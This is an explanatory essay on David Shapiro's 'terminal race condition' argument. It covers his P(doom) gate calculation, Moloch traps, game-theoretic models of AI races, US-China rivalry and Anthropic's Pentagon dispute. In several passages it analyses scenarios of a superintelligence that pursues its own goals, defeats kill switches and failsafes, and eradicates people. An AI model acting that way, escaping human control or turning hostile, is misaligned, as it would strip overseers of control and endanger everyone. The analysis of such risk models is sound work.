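# David Shapiro's "terminal race condition" argument about competitive AI development

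## What did David Shapiro mean by a "terminal race condition"?

David Shapiro, an American YouTuber and Substack writer, uses "terminal race condition" to mean competition that drives developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to put speed ahead of safety, with results that may be irreversible. He argues that this competition, among companies and among nations, is more dangerous than the machines themselves. The phrase is part of a wider debate about existential risk from AI, the risk that the technology kills most or all people or permanently ruins their prospects. Many writers in that debate worry most about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend, but Shapiro thinks alignment is the easier part.

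In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 317*, Shapiro recalls that the release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, drew him from cloud automation engineering into alignment. He believed then, naively, as he now sees it, that AI would inevitably kill everyone. He began fine-tuning GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3, which means training them further to shape their behaviour. In 2023 he launched the GATO framework, a plan for aligning AI worldwide. *Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI* (2023) quotes him presenting it as the "crowning achievement" of his work and of the community around him.

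He then left AI safety, and he has given different reasons for leaving. He told Rutt that the field was crowded with people who had no relevant training, and that universities, laboratories and governments had begun to take the problem seriously without him. In an April 2025 post, he said the movement had offered him thought experiments and no hard data, according to Personal Learnings' *David Shapiro*, a third-party catalogue that summarizes his newsletter posts. By then he regularly criticized "doomers", his word for people who think AI will inevitably drive humanity extinct. Much of his recent writing is about "post-labor economics", his theory of how people could keep an income and some political power once machines do most paid work.

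### The borrowed term

In programming, a "race condition" is a fault in which the result depends on which of several processes finishes first. Suppose a bank account holds $100, and two cash machines each receive a request for $80 at the same moment. Each machine's program reads the balance, checks that it covers the request, pays out, and records the new balance. If the first program finishes before the second starts, the second reads $20 and declines the request. But if both read the balance before either records a new one, each reads $100, pays out $80, and records $20. The bank has now paid out $160, yet the ledger looks normal. Testing either program alone would not reveal the fault. The usual fix is a lock, which makes the second program wait for the first.

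This example partly fits AI development, because each company may follow a policy that looks sensible on its own while the policies together produce a disaster. But the cash machines are not competing to be first, whereas Shapiro's developers are, and they cut corners to get there. His "race" therefore draws at least as much on the idea of an arms race as on the software bug.

The word "terminal" adds finality. A bank can discover the missing $60 the next morning and try to recover it, but nobody can reverse the outcome of a terminal race, so the racers get no chance to learn from the mistake. As an automation engineer, Shapiro would know the computing term well, but Personal Learnings contains no explanation from him of why he chose it. The link to software is an inference from his trade and his choice of words.

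### The argument of July 2024

Shapiro's post "My (Unfiltered) Take on AI Safety", dated 5 July 2024, centres on the phrase "terminal race condition". Personal Learnings summarises his argument, in its own words rather than his, as three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI itself is relatively easy to align.
2. Competition pushes companies and nations to race past safety. Shapiro links this pressure to "Moloch", a nickname for situations in which competition makes everyone sacrifice something they all value.
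3. The gravest existential threat is bioweapons, and not an AI that turns on its makers.
4. Therefore the real danger lies in human competition, the terminal race condition, and "Skynet" scenarios, so called after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, are a distraction.

The first two premises are in tension. An easy safety measure protects people only if developers take it, and the second premise gives a reason to expect that they won't. Many disasters have happened because people skipped a step that everyone knew how to do. So the ease of alignment doesn't by itself rule out a rogue machine. Shapiro would also need to show that alignment is cheap or profitable enough for developers to do it while racing each other.

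There is a different kind of gap between the second and third premises, because the summary has no step linking the race to a bioweapon. One possible link is that a hurried company might release a model before checking whether it can help an amateur grow a pathogen. But a malicious group could also misuse an AI system developed without hurry, so the race may make a bioweapon more likely without being the main cause of one.

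### Who is racing?

In the July post, the racers are companies and nations, but Shapiro may have used the term differently elsewhere. On 25 August 2024, in a post titled "Claude is a Benevolent Entity", he published a long conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and declared that Anthropic had in effect solved alignment. According to a summary in Personal Learnings, the conversation covered terminal race conditions, the preservation of species, the design of benevolent successors to humanity, and ways of verifying alignment by cryptography and game theory. Given the other topics, the racers here could well be AI systems competing with one another, but the summary doesn't specify.

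By February 2025, Shapiro was applying the phrase to a race between the United States and China on efficiency. This changed both the competitors and what they were competing on. Efficiency does not obviously conflict with safety, since a developer can make a model cheaper to run without skipping any safety tests. Proof that the two countries compete on cost would therefore not show that either has stopped being careful.

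The possible remedies depend on whether he means a race among companies or among AI systems. Governments can identify companies and regulate them through laws or treaties. A race among AI systems would run at machine speed, and any limits on it would have to be built into the systems or the network that connects them.

The July 2024 post is the earliest one to which Personal Learnings attaches the phrase, but Shapiro may have used it before then, since the catalogue covers newsletters and he was already making videos and GATO material in 2023. The opening description in *The GATO Framework* names AI alignment and "the control problem" as its subjects and promises to avert "potential cataclysms", but does not mention a race. GATO was never limited to single models, though. According to Personal Learnings' summary of a February 2026 post, Shapiro describes GATO as three layers of alignment,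 for models, agents and networks, and argues that focusing on one monolithic superintelligence misses failures that arise only when many agents interact. A machine-against-machine sense of "terminal race condition" would fit that scheme, and may even be the older one. But his interest in networks of AI is not evidence that he used the phrase for them, and the date of its first use remains unsettled.

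### If alignment is easy, what makes the race terminal?

Less than seven weeks after the July post, Shapiro put a number on the danger from AI. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity, and his had stood at around 30%. On 21 August Shapiro (2024), in *My P(DOOM) is now 12.70%*, broke the route to catastrophe into four gates, all of which must open:

- **Soon.** Artificial superintelligence arrives within ten years. He defines it loosely as a machine that thinks many times faster than people and has a "cognitive horizon" many orders of magnitude beyond theirs.
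- **Agentic.** The machine pursues goals of its own. Shapiro contrasts this with an autonomous machine, which works without supervision but at human direction.
- **Uncontrollable.** Kill switches, supervising systems and other failsafes do not hold it.
- **Hostile.** It chooses to eradicate people. He assumes that so capable a reasoner would be unlikely to kill them by accident.

He filled in the gates twice, once from polls of his online audience and once from his own judgement, and multiplied.

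| Gate | Audience polls | Shapiro's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | 65% | 40% |
| Agentic | 70.25% | 20% |
| Uncontrollable | 68.25% | 80% |
| Hostile | 40.75% | 30% |
| Product | 12.70% | 1.92% |

Shapiro used the audience's 12.7% as his headline figure because, he said, his audience is often right when he is wrong. He also disclosed that the same audience gave 37.5% when asked bluntly whether AI would kill everyone, and 59% when asked how bad it would be to lose control of a superintelligence. His own estimates are somewhat inconsistent too. Earlier in the newsletter he puts the chance of hostility at around 50%, which would raise his result from 1.92% to 3.2%.

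Shapiro gives competition no gate of its own, and where he does bring it in, it lowers the risk. He expects market forces to keep selecting machines that are autonomous over machines that are agentic, and to produce failsafes that keep human goals first. That is part of his case for setting the second gate at only 20%. In July he had argued that competition drove companies to neglect safety, but by August he was treating it as a reason to expect safety. Personal Learnings reports that he took a similar view in February 2026, when he compared market selection to the domestication that turned wolves into dogs and concluded that the problem of controlling AI never materialises.

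Shapiro's product also leaves out bioweapons, which he had ranked as the gravest threat in July. He writes that if a superintelligence is autonomous but not agentic, there is very little to worry about, "aside from malicious humans, of course". His product therefore estimates the chance of a rogue machine, the scenario he had told readers to stop worrying about. Neither the 12.7% nor the fall from 30% measures how dangerous he thinks the race is.

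One could put the race back in without adding a fifth gate, because it affects at least three of the existing ones. Shapiro says that if superintelligence arrives later, there will be more time to study outcomes and mitigations, but a race shortens that time. He is reassured that making a model agentic takes extra work, since developers must specially train it and then give it memory, planning ability and access to other software. That work won't deter a company whose rivals are already selling agents. Failsafes also take time and money, so a developer who fears coming second has a motive to skimp on them.

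This is also a problem for the multiplication. Multiplying four separate percentages gives the right answer only if the gates are independent, or if each estimate assumes that the earlier gates have already opened. Shapiro's own 80% for loss of control meets the second condition, because he applies it only to a superintelligence that has arrived quickly and is fully agentic. The questions he says he asked his audience don't include that assumption. A race that affects several gates in the same direction would make them dependent on one another.

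An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a fierce race, where each of four gates has an 80% chance of opening, and a calm one, where each has a 40% chance. People who cannot tell which world they live in will answer 60% to each of four poll questions, and multiplying their answers gives about 13%, close to Shapiro's headline figure. But the chance of all four gates opening is about 41% in the world with the race, a figure Shapiro himself calculates as a pessimist's case, and under 3% in the calm one. The average is about 22%, so ignoring the race misses two-fifths of the risk. Different numbers would change the size of the error, but ignoring the race would still understate the risk as long as the race raises the odds at every gate.

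Shapiro calls alignment easy, yet he gives an 80% chance that people would lose control if a superintelligence arrived quickly and had goals of its own. His optimism must then rest on the expectation that developers will not build such a machine and that such goals will not emerge on their own. He says he sees no evidence that power-seeking emerges, and he sees large economic advantages in machines that do as people ask. His claim that alignment is easy is therefore in good part a forecast about what customers will pay for, and so about competition.

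The two positions can be reconciled, though Shapiro does not spell out how in the August newsletter. Market pressure is much better at discouraging products that harm their buyers than products that harm strangers at the buyer's request. Competition could therefore produce machines that obey their users, as he expects in August, while giving developers little reason to pay for protection against a user who wants a pathogen. Alignment, in the sense of obedience, would be easy, but the race would still be terminal because some of the users the machines obeyed would be malicious. On this reading, the July argument depends mostly on its third premise, and whether it succeeds depends on how much AI helps someone trying to make a bioweapon.

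Shapiro wrote in August that trustworthy superintelligences could counter misuse by serving as watchdogs and police against rogue agents and rogue actors. That would work if they were in place before the attacker was ready. If they were not, the result would depend on which of two processes finished first, which programmers call a race condition.

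## Why would developers who see the danger keep racing?

Shapiro expects developers to keep racing even if they think the race could end in disaster, and he blames Moloch. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and gave it the meaning it now has in debates about AI. Alexander starts from the question "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" (quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, a set of extracts from the essay). He thinks nobody does so on purpose. Each person responds sensibly to what the others are doing, and together they produce a result that none of them wants. He talks of a demon only to emphasize how little the system resembles an agent.

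The traps he describes follow the same pattern. People are competing for one thing, and someone finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else that everybody values. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest copy them or drop out. Once everyone has done it, the competitors are in roughly the same position as before, but without what they gave up.

People can see the danger and still walk into it, as in the dollar auction, one of Alexander's examples. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the runner-up must also pay their own bid. Suppose Ann has bid 95 cents and Bob 90. Bob will lose 90 cents if he stops and nothing if he wins with a bid of a dollar, so he bids a dollar. Ann will now lose 95 cents if she stops but only five if she wins with a bid of $1.05. Both know they are overpaying, but at every step another bid looks cheaper than stopping.

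### Shapiro's version

Shapiro took up the idea in "The Inexorability of Human Nature: Moloch Traps", a post of 6 June 2024. According to Personal Learnings' summary, he treats Moloch as a story about coordination failures and builds it from standard concepts in economics and game theory. These include externalities, which are costs that fall on outsiders, and perverse incentives, which reward people for doing harm. He also uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own, and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Finally, he uses the Byzantine generals problem, in which armies must agree on a plan by messenger when some of the generals may be traitors.

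Shapiro says such contests tend towards three end states: consolidation, anarchy and utopia. He also argues that humanity coordinates through shared narratives, so far science, capitalism and democracy, and that it may need a fourth. Alexander had hoped for a "Gardener", an entity that would optimise for human values and end the competition. Shapiro's narratives would leave the competitors in place but change what they believe about one another.

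Little of this was new in 2024. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled developers who skimp on safety to finish first, and it predates Alexander's essay. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, likens its model to work on arms races that Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside published in 2023. Shapiro's contributions are the phrase "terminal race condition" and the unusual combination of fearing the race and being confident that alignment is easy.

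In January 2026 he extended Moloch to the economy. Personal Learnings summarises his post "Technofeudalism is the Default Trajectory" as an argument that capitalism, neoliberalism, democracy and automation together lead to technofeudalism unless something intervenes. *Techno-Feudalism and the Neo-Bourgeoises* (Shapiro, 2026), sent out a week later, describes the result as an economy in which a tiny elite trades among itself and the majority drops out. Each firm saves money by replacing its workers with machines, but workers are also customers. When every firm does this, the machines can produce almost anything, but the customers have no income to buy it. Workers could once check employers' power by striking, quitting or boycotting, because employers needed them. Shapiro thinks automation removes that check, and that the only way out is a higher level of organisation, as when single cells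 combined into larger organisms.

This looks like a Moloch trap, but not obviously a terminal one. Wages would fall visibly over years, and a government could tax the machines' owners along the way. A race to build a dangerous AI system might not leave governments time to intervene.

### A trap or an equilibrium?

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt suggested that Shapiro's essays on automation lacked the idea of a multipolar trap. Rutt explained that in such a trap, people compete on tolerable terms until one adopts a strategy that brings a quick advantage. The others must then copy it, even though everyone ends up worse off. His example was farming. Foragers may have lived better than early farmers, but farming supported perhaps ten times as many people on the same land, and the farmers could overrun neighbours who kept foraging.

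Shapiro replied that he prefers to think of this as a Nash equilibrium, and that talk of multipolar traps overcomplicates existing theory. He said the large powers innovate by default because each expects that if it holds back, another will not.

The choice of term matters more than Shapiro allowed. Unlike a multipolar trap, a Nash equilibrium isn't bad by definition. When all drivers keep to the left, they are in a Nash equilibrium because none of them wants to switch sides alone. A game can also have more than one equilibrium, as this one does, since all keeping to the right would be another. So if the AI race is a Nash equilibrium, that explains why no company quits on its own, but it doesn't follow that the companies had to end up racing. Mutual caution might be an equilibrium too, in which case they are racing because they don't trust each other to be cautious.

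### How fear changes the game

An invented example, which is not Shapiro's, can separate the two cases. Two developers each decide whether to be careful or to race. They gain 6 each if both are careful and 5 each if both race. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gets nothing. Racing also brings a chance of catastrophe, 5% if one developer races and 10% if both do, and a catastrophe costs each of them an amount L. These are the payoffs after subtracting the expected loss:

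| | L = 40 | L = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races | 8 for the racer, −2 for the other | 5.5 for the racer, −4.5 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −4 each |

With L at 40, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival is careful, a developer gets 8 by racing and 6 by being careful. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and −2 by being careful. Both therefore race, and each gets 1. With L at 90, this becomes an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so. A developer with a careful rival now gets 6 by being careful and only 5.5 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because it gets −4 by racing and −4.5 by being careful.

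The prisoner's dilemma ends when the loss L reaches 80, because a 5% chance of losing 80 cancels the extra 4 that a developer can gain by racing against a careful rival. Once L passes 100, racing is the worse choice even if the rival races. Between those values, the better choice depends on how likely a developer thinks its rival is to be careful. At L = 90, it should be careful if it thinks that chance is at least 50%, and at L = 95, a 25% chance is enough.

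The more both sides believe the race is terminal, the weaker Shapiro's case that competition forces them to run it. He used similar reasoning himself in a post of 4 January 2026 about whether a rich elite would get rid of people it no longer needed. According to Personal Learnings, he argued that such a plan would defeat itself and that cooperation remains the best policy, because everyone shares one planet and nobody has a credible way off it. The same reasoning applies to AI developers.

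The example also shows more precisely how Shapiro's shared narratives might help. In an assurance game, each developer would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, and a story that each side believes and knows the other believes might create that trust. Trust alone would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer gains by racing even if it trusts its rival completely.

### Why they might race anyway

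Developers may see the danger but think it is small. A developer who put the chances of catastrophe at 2% and 4%, instead of 5% and 10%, would again face a prisoner's dilemma, even with L at 90. Developers who agree with Shapiro that alignment is easy therefore have less reason to slow down. If Shapiro's optimism spread through the industry, it would strengthen the race he warns about.

Developers may also disagree about L. Suppose one believes it is 40 and the other believes it is 90. The less worried one races whatever the other does, and the other, knowing this, races too to avoid the worst payoff. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this problem with the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several parties who can each act alone may decide the outcome for all. The article also suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk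 of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable.

Shapiro also lists externalities. A company can lose no more than its whole value in a catastrophe, however many people die. Its directors may fear for their own lives and their families, which should make them somewhat more cautious. Still, the loss L that the company considers could be 40 when the loss to the world is thousands of times larger. The company can therefore see the danger and keep racing, because others would bear most of the loss.

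### What the formal models add

Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

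If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of the n teams settles on s = μ/(en), or on complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The formula balances two effects of cutting a corner. The team becomes more likely to win, which matters more to it the more it dislikes its rivals. But it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, and in a crowded field those cases are rare. With μ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

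| Teams and enmity | No skill known | Own skill known | All skills known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make things worse throughout the table, but Armstrong and colleagues find an exception for extra teams when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. With more teams, the winner is then more likely to be a strong one that has no need to take risks. The researchers were more surprised to find that the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' skill. A team that knows it is weak takes risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

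So competition can produce a high risk of disaster among teams that all understand the risk, as Shapiro says. But e is the ratio of how much a team minds losing to a rival to how much it minds a disaster, so e falls as the team comes to dread disaster more. In the calmest case in the table, a lower e is enough to remove the risk altogether.

More recent models include the fear explicitly. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk exceeds the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race or pause, and assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. It measures the harm from losing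 control, C, relative to the value of a safe victory, which it sets at 1.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, the formulas make racing the only stable outcome when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above 8.9, each state does best to pause whatever the other does, so a state that regards human extinction as more than nine times as bad as winning is good should pause. These thresholds depend heavily on the 15% risk, and a government that believed the risk was 1% would need a far larger C to reach the same conclusion.

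An uneven race is harder to stop. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. By the same formulas, the leader will pause even if its rival doesn't once C passes about 1.4, but the rival will keep racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. There is some evidence that people behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponents' last move. The participants didn't risk extinction, so the experiment is better evidence about the temptation to catch up than about how fear restrains people.

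All these models leave out the fact that real companies constantly watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger appears when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of the safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. When it is high, holding development to the speed of safety research ("pacing") is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. When the risk is in the middle range, both pacing and unconditional racing are equilibria.

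One of their middle cases comes close to explaining why developers who see the danger keep racing. If the firms start level, pacing together is worth 0.40 for each unit of a firm's current profit, and racing together is worth about 0.345. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival never slows. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down first.

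Fudenberg and Koh conclude that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues conclude about information. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so what they learn about a rival can only tempt them to take more risk, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach by racing, and that threat deters breaches. Since AI companies release models every few months and react to each other's releases, Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic.

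One side's racing can also make the other more likely to race. Partly for this reason, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects to describing the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. A single-move prisoner's dilemma leaves out this effect because neither player's choice can influence the other's. If a developer's own haste convinces its rival to hurry, the developer has a poor excuse in saying that the rival would have raced anyway.

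### Does Moloch usually win?

Societies escape many traps of this kind. People make laws, keep promises and sometimes turn down money. In his 2019 essay *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if competition really consumed everything people could trade away, the world should have much less of value left than it does. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* agrees that bad incentives cause many problems, but finds Alexander too pessimistic and too ready to assume complete selfishness.

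AI looks in some ways like one of the easier cases. A few companies lead the field, and they can talk to each other more easily than a thousand fishing crews can. They have rich backers, so they have room for some caution. A government can also impose the same safety rule on all the companies in its territory, so none of them has to fear being the only one to obey.

The best reply is that most of those escapes came late. Early industrialists put children to work beside machines that mangled their limbs, as Shapiro reminded Rutt, and effective laws came only after generations of visible injuries. A terminal race leaves no time for that, so a long record of recoveries is less reassuring than it seems. But this reply is about how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is, and it gives developers who accept it another reason to be careful.

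Shapiro's case would be stronger if it rested on the bioweapon, which he ranks as the gravest threat. In the invented example, fear can give a developer a reason to be careful because its care always lowers the chance of catastrophe, even when its rival races. That may not hold for a pathogen. If one company's model refuses to help an attacker and another's will help, the attacker uses the other model, and the first company has given up sales without making anyone safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% whether one developer races or both do. Against a racing rival, a careful developer gets 0 minus a tenth of L and a racing one gets 5 minus a tenth of L, so racing is better by 5 however large L is. Two careful developers would still have good reason to stay careful at any L above 40, but once one of them races, no amount of fear gives the other a selfish reason to be careful.

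## How does US-China rivalry fit in, and have events borne the argument out?

A government's safety rules do not bind companies abroad, so rivalry between the United States and China could keep the race going even if each country had its own developers under control.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Shapiro backed his claim that large powers innovate by default with the history of states that held back. Tsarist Russia's aristocrats had no incentive to industrialise, he said, because they wanted their peasants poor and uneducated. Russia later advanced abruptly through revolution and Leninism, and he thinks it is still suffering from the delay. China was also slow, and made many mistakes trying to catch up during the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. His other example was Japan before the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which began its drive to industrialise. Rutt had just described how Japan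 found itself at the mercy of foreign powers, copied the British, Americans and Germans, and became a first-class industrial power in under a century.

Shapiro's examples of Russia and China count against haste as well as delay. He told Rutt that when people try to redesign a whole society around a new technology or idea, millions generally die.

The Russian example is also better evidence against refusing a technology than against adopting one carefully. Russia's nobles put off industry for generations, whereas a developer who tests a model for dangerous abilities loses weeks or months. Japan began industrializing decades after Britain and still defeated Russia in 1905. For the lesson to apply to AI, Shapiro would need to show that a short lead can become permanent.

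Shapiro told Rutt that offensive realism, political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory, helps explain the pattern. In his version, you can predict who will go to war with whom from their steel, soldiers and energy, and a state that can conquer its neighbour will. Mearsheimer (2025) refers readers to his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* for the full theory. The theory assumes that there is no government above the states, that every great power can do the others some harm, and that none can be sure what the others intend. A state that wants above all to survive then does best to become as powerful as it can. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025) contrasts this with defensive realism, which assumes that states aim to survive rather than to maximise power.

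Shapiro's summary of Mearsheimer's offensive realism leaves out how states weigh risk. In Mearsheimer's theory, states seek power because it helps them survive, and he doesn't expect them to enter wars that would ruin them. Offensive realism therefore predicts an AI race only while governments think the winner would survive to benefit from it.

Shapiro applied the rivalry to AI policy in his 19 August 2024 post, "The Case for Accelerationism". According to Personal Learnings' summary, he argued that a pause was unworkable because China would not pause its underlying capacity and America would not give up its lead. "Underlying capacity" presumably means things like chips, power stations and trained researchers. If so, China could sign a pause on training large models and keep building everything it needed to resume.

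In May 2026, Shapiro gave the rivalry a different role in his argument. *You're not ready for how AI will refactor society* ranks it as the first and most powerful of three forces pushing the world towards technofeudalism. The second is capitalism, which is paying for the building of AI data centres, which he calls the largest private megaproject in history. The third is everyone's habit of choosing the cheaper option. He calls the rivalry "Cold War 2.0" and says it guarantees that AI and robotics will be political priorities for decades. But he calls the outcome "overdetermined", which suggests that the other two forces could produce it even if Washington and Beijing made peace.

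### The security dilemma

States can fall into an arms race without wanting power for its own sake. In a "security dilemma", one state acts to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Mearsheimer sees no way out of this, because no state can be sure of another's intentions. Defensive realists are more hopeful, because a state that only wants to survive can stop arming once it feels safe, and inspections might help it feel safe.

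AI makes the dilemma worse, because a rival cannot easily tell a defensive programme from an offensive one. A model that finds holes in software can help to patch them or to break in. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI before it succeeded. They want governments to build a system of deterrence on that threat, like nuclear deterrence. If they are right, the rivalry that drives the race would also limit it, because a sprint for the lead would invite attack.

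*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also borrows from nuclear strategy. It models the contest between the United States and China as a series of moves, so each government can respond to what the other has just done. Shapiro's "if you don't, someone else will" doesn't allow for such responses.

### What would caution cost?

Scott Alexander, who wrote the Moloch essay, accepts for the sake of argument that America should win, and asks how much safety rules would slow it down. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. The main American safety bills he considers would make the biggest companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help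 cause mass casualties.

He estimates the cost of testing from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already do it. A large company might spend $25 million, a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He allows perhaps another 1% for the next round of rules, which would shrink America's advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

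The $25 billion figure may be too high. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If a run cost $1 billion, the testing would come to 2.5% of it, and Alexander's tenfold allowance for staff and delay would raise that to 25%. America would then have eight times China's effective computing power instead of ten, which would narrow its lead but not lose it the race.

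Chip exports matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales. Yet he finds that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, who say the rules would help China win, also support selling it the chips. Nvidia, which makes them, lobbies for the sales. If fear of China governed American policy as firmly as Shapiro supposes, these sales should be among the first things Washington bans. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's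 Senate testimony*.

The export controls fit the security dilemma. Washington cut chip exports to protect its lead, and China responded by speeding up its own chip industry. Some people therefore argue that the US should keep its lead modest to avoid frightening China into working harder. Alexander finds this too clever, and points out that anyone who believes it can't also object to safety rules on the grounds that they narrow the lead.

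He also doubts that China is running the same race. He describes its strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting models a year or two behind America's and getting ahead by using them in factories, robots and drones. A country with that plan doesn't need to match every shortcut an American developer takes in training.

None of this refutes Shapiro's argument about a pause, which would cost far more than 2%. Alexander says that most people who want a pause want both countries to stop together. But his figures do undermine the broader inference that the rivalry leaves American developers no room to be careful.

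### Have the rivals coordinated?

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

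The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. These announcements don't oblige either country to limit a model, admit an inspector or slow AI development.

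An incident channel could still help with the security dilemma. If an AI system in one country accidentally disrupted a network in the other, officials could explain what happened before anyone retaliated. But the channel wouldn't necessarily slow a race. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, and their combined nuclear arsenal kept growing into the 1980s. The talks are evidence against the idea that rivals cannot agree on anything, but they don't affect Shapiro's narrower claims about China's capacity and America's lead.

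American companies promised more on 29 September 2026, when they joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that minimum standards on internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors.

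A shared deadline removes one excuse for cutting corners, because a company that pays for an audit knows its main American rivals have promised to pay for one too. But the promise is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation and the anger of the White House, and none of the six companies is Chinese. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* also quotes a speech in which the president who signed the accord declared that America is "going to win" the AI race. The accord will face a harder test if an auditor finds a problem that ought to delay a release.

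### Did the Pentagon punish caution?

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). The company insisted on two "red lines": no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department then decided that its AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* describes a memo requiring officials to put those words into every such contract within 180 days.

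By February 2026 the talks had broken down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the terms or face contract cancellation, designation as a "supply chain risk", or compulsion under the Defense Production Act. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* explains that the Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the military commandeer private companies' facilities, and that the government normally reserves the supply chain risk designation for foreign companies. Anthropic refused. On 27 February it became the first American company to receive the designation, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal.

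The next day, in *Anthropic has played the game, and lost*, Shapiro treated this as a lesson in structural realism, the family of theories that includes Mearsheimer's. He argued that power decides such contests and that Anthropic had mistaken its principles for leverage. The government already had replacements, including Elon Musk's xAI, which had signed a deal for classified networks days earlier. Other companies' models could also analyse surveillance data, so Anthropic's refusal would not stop the surveillance. He concluded that "the market selects for the willing" and called Anthropic's stand a "unilateral disarmament".

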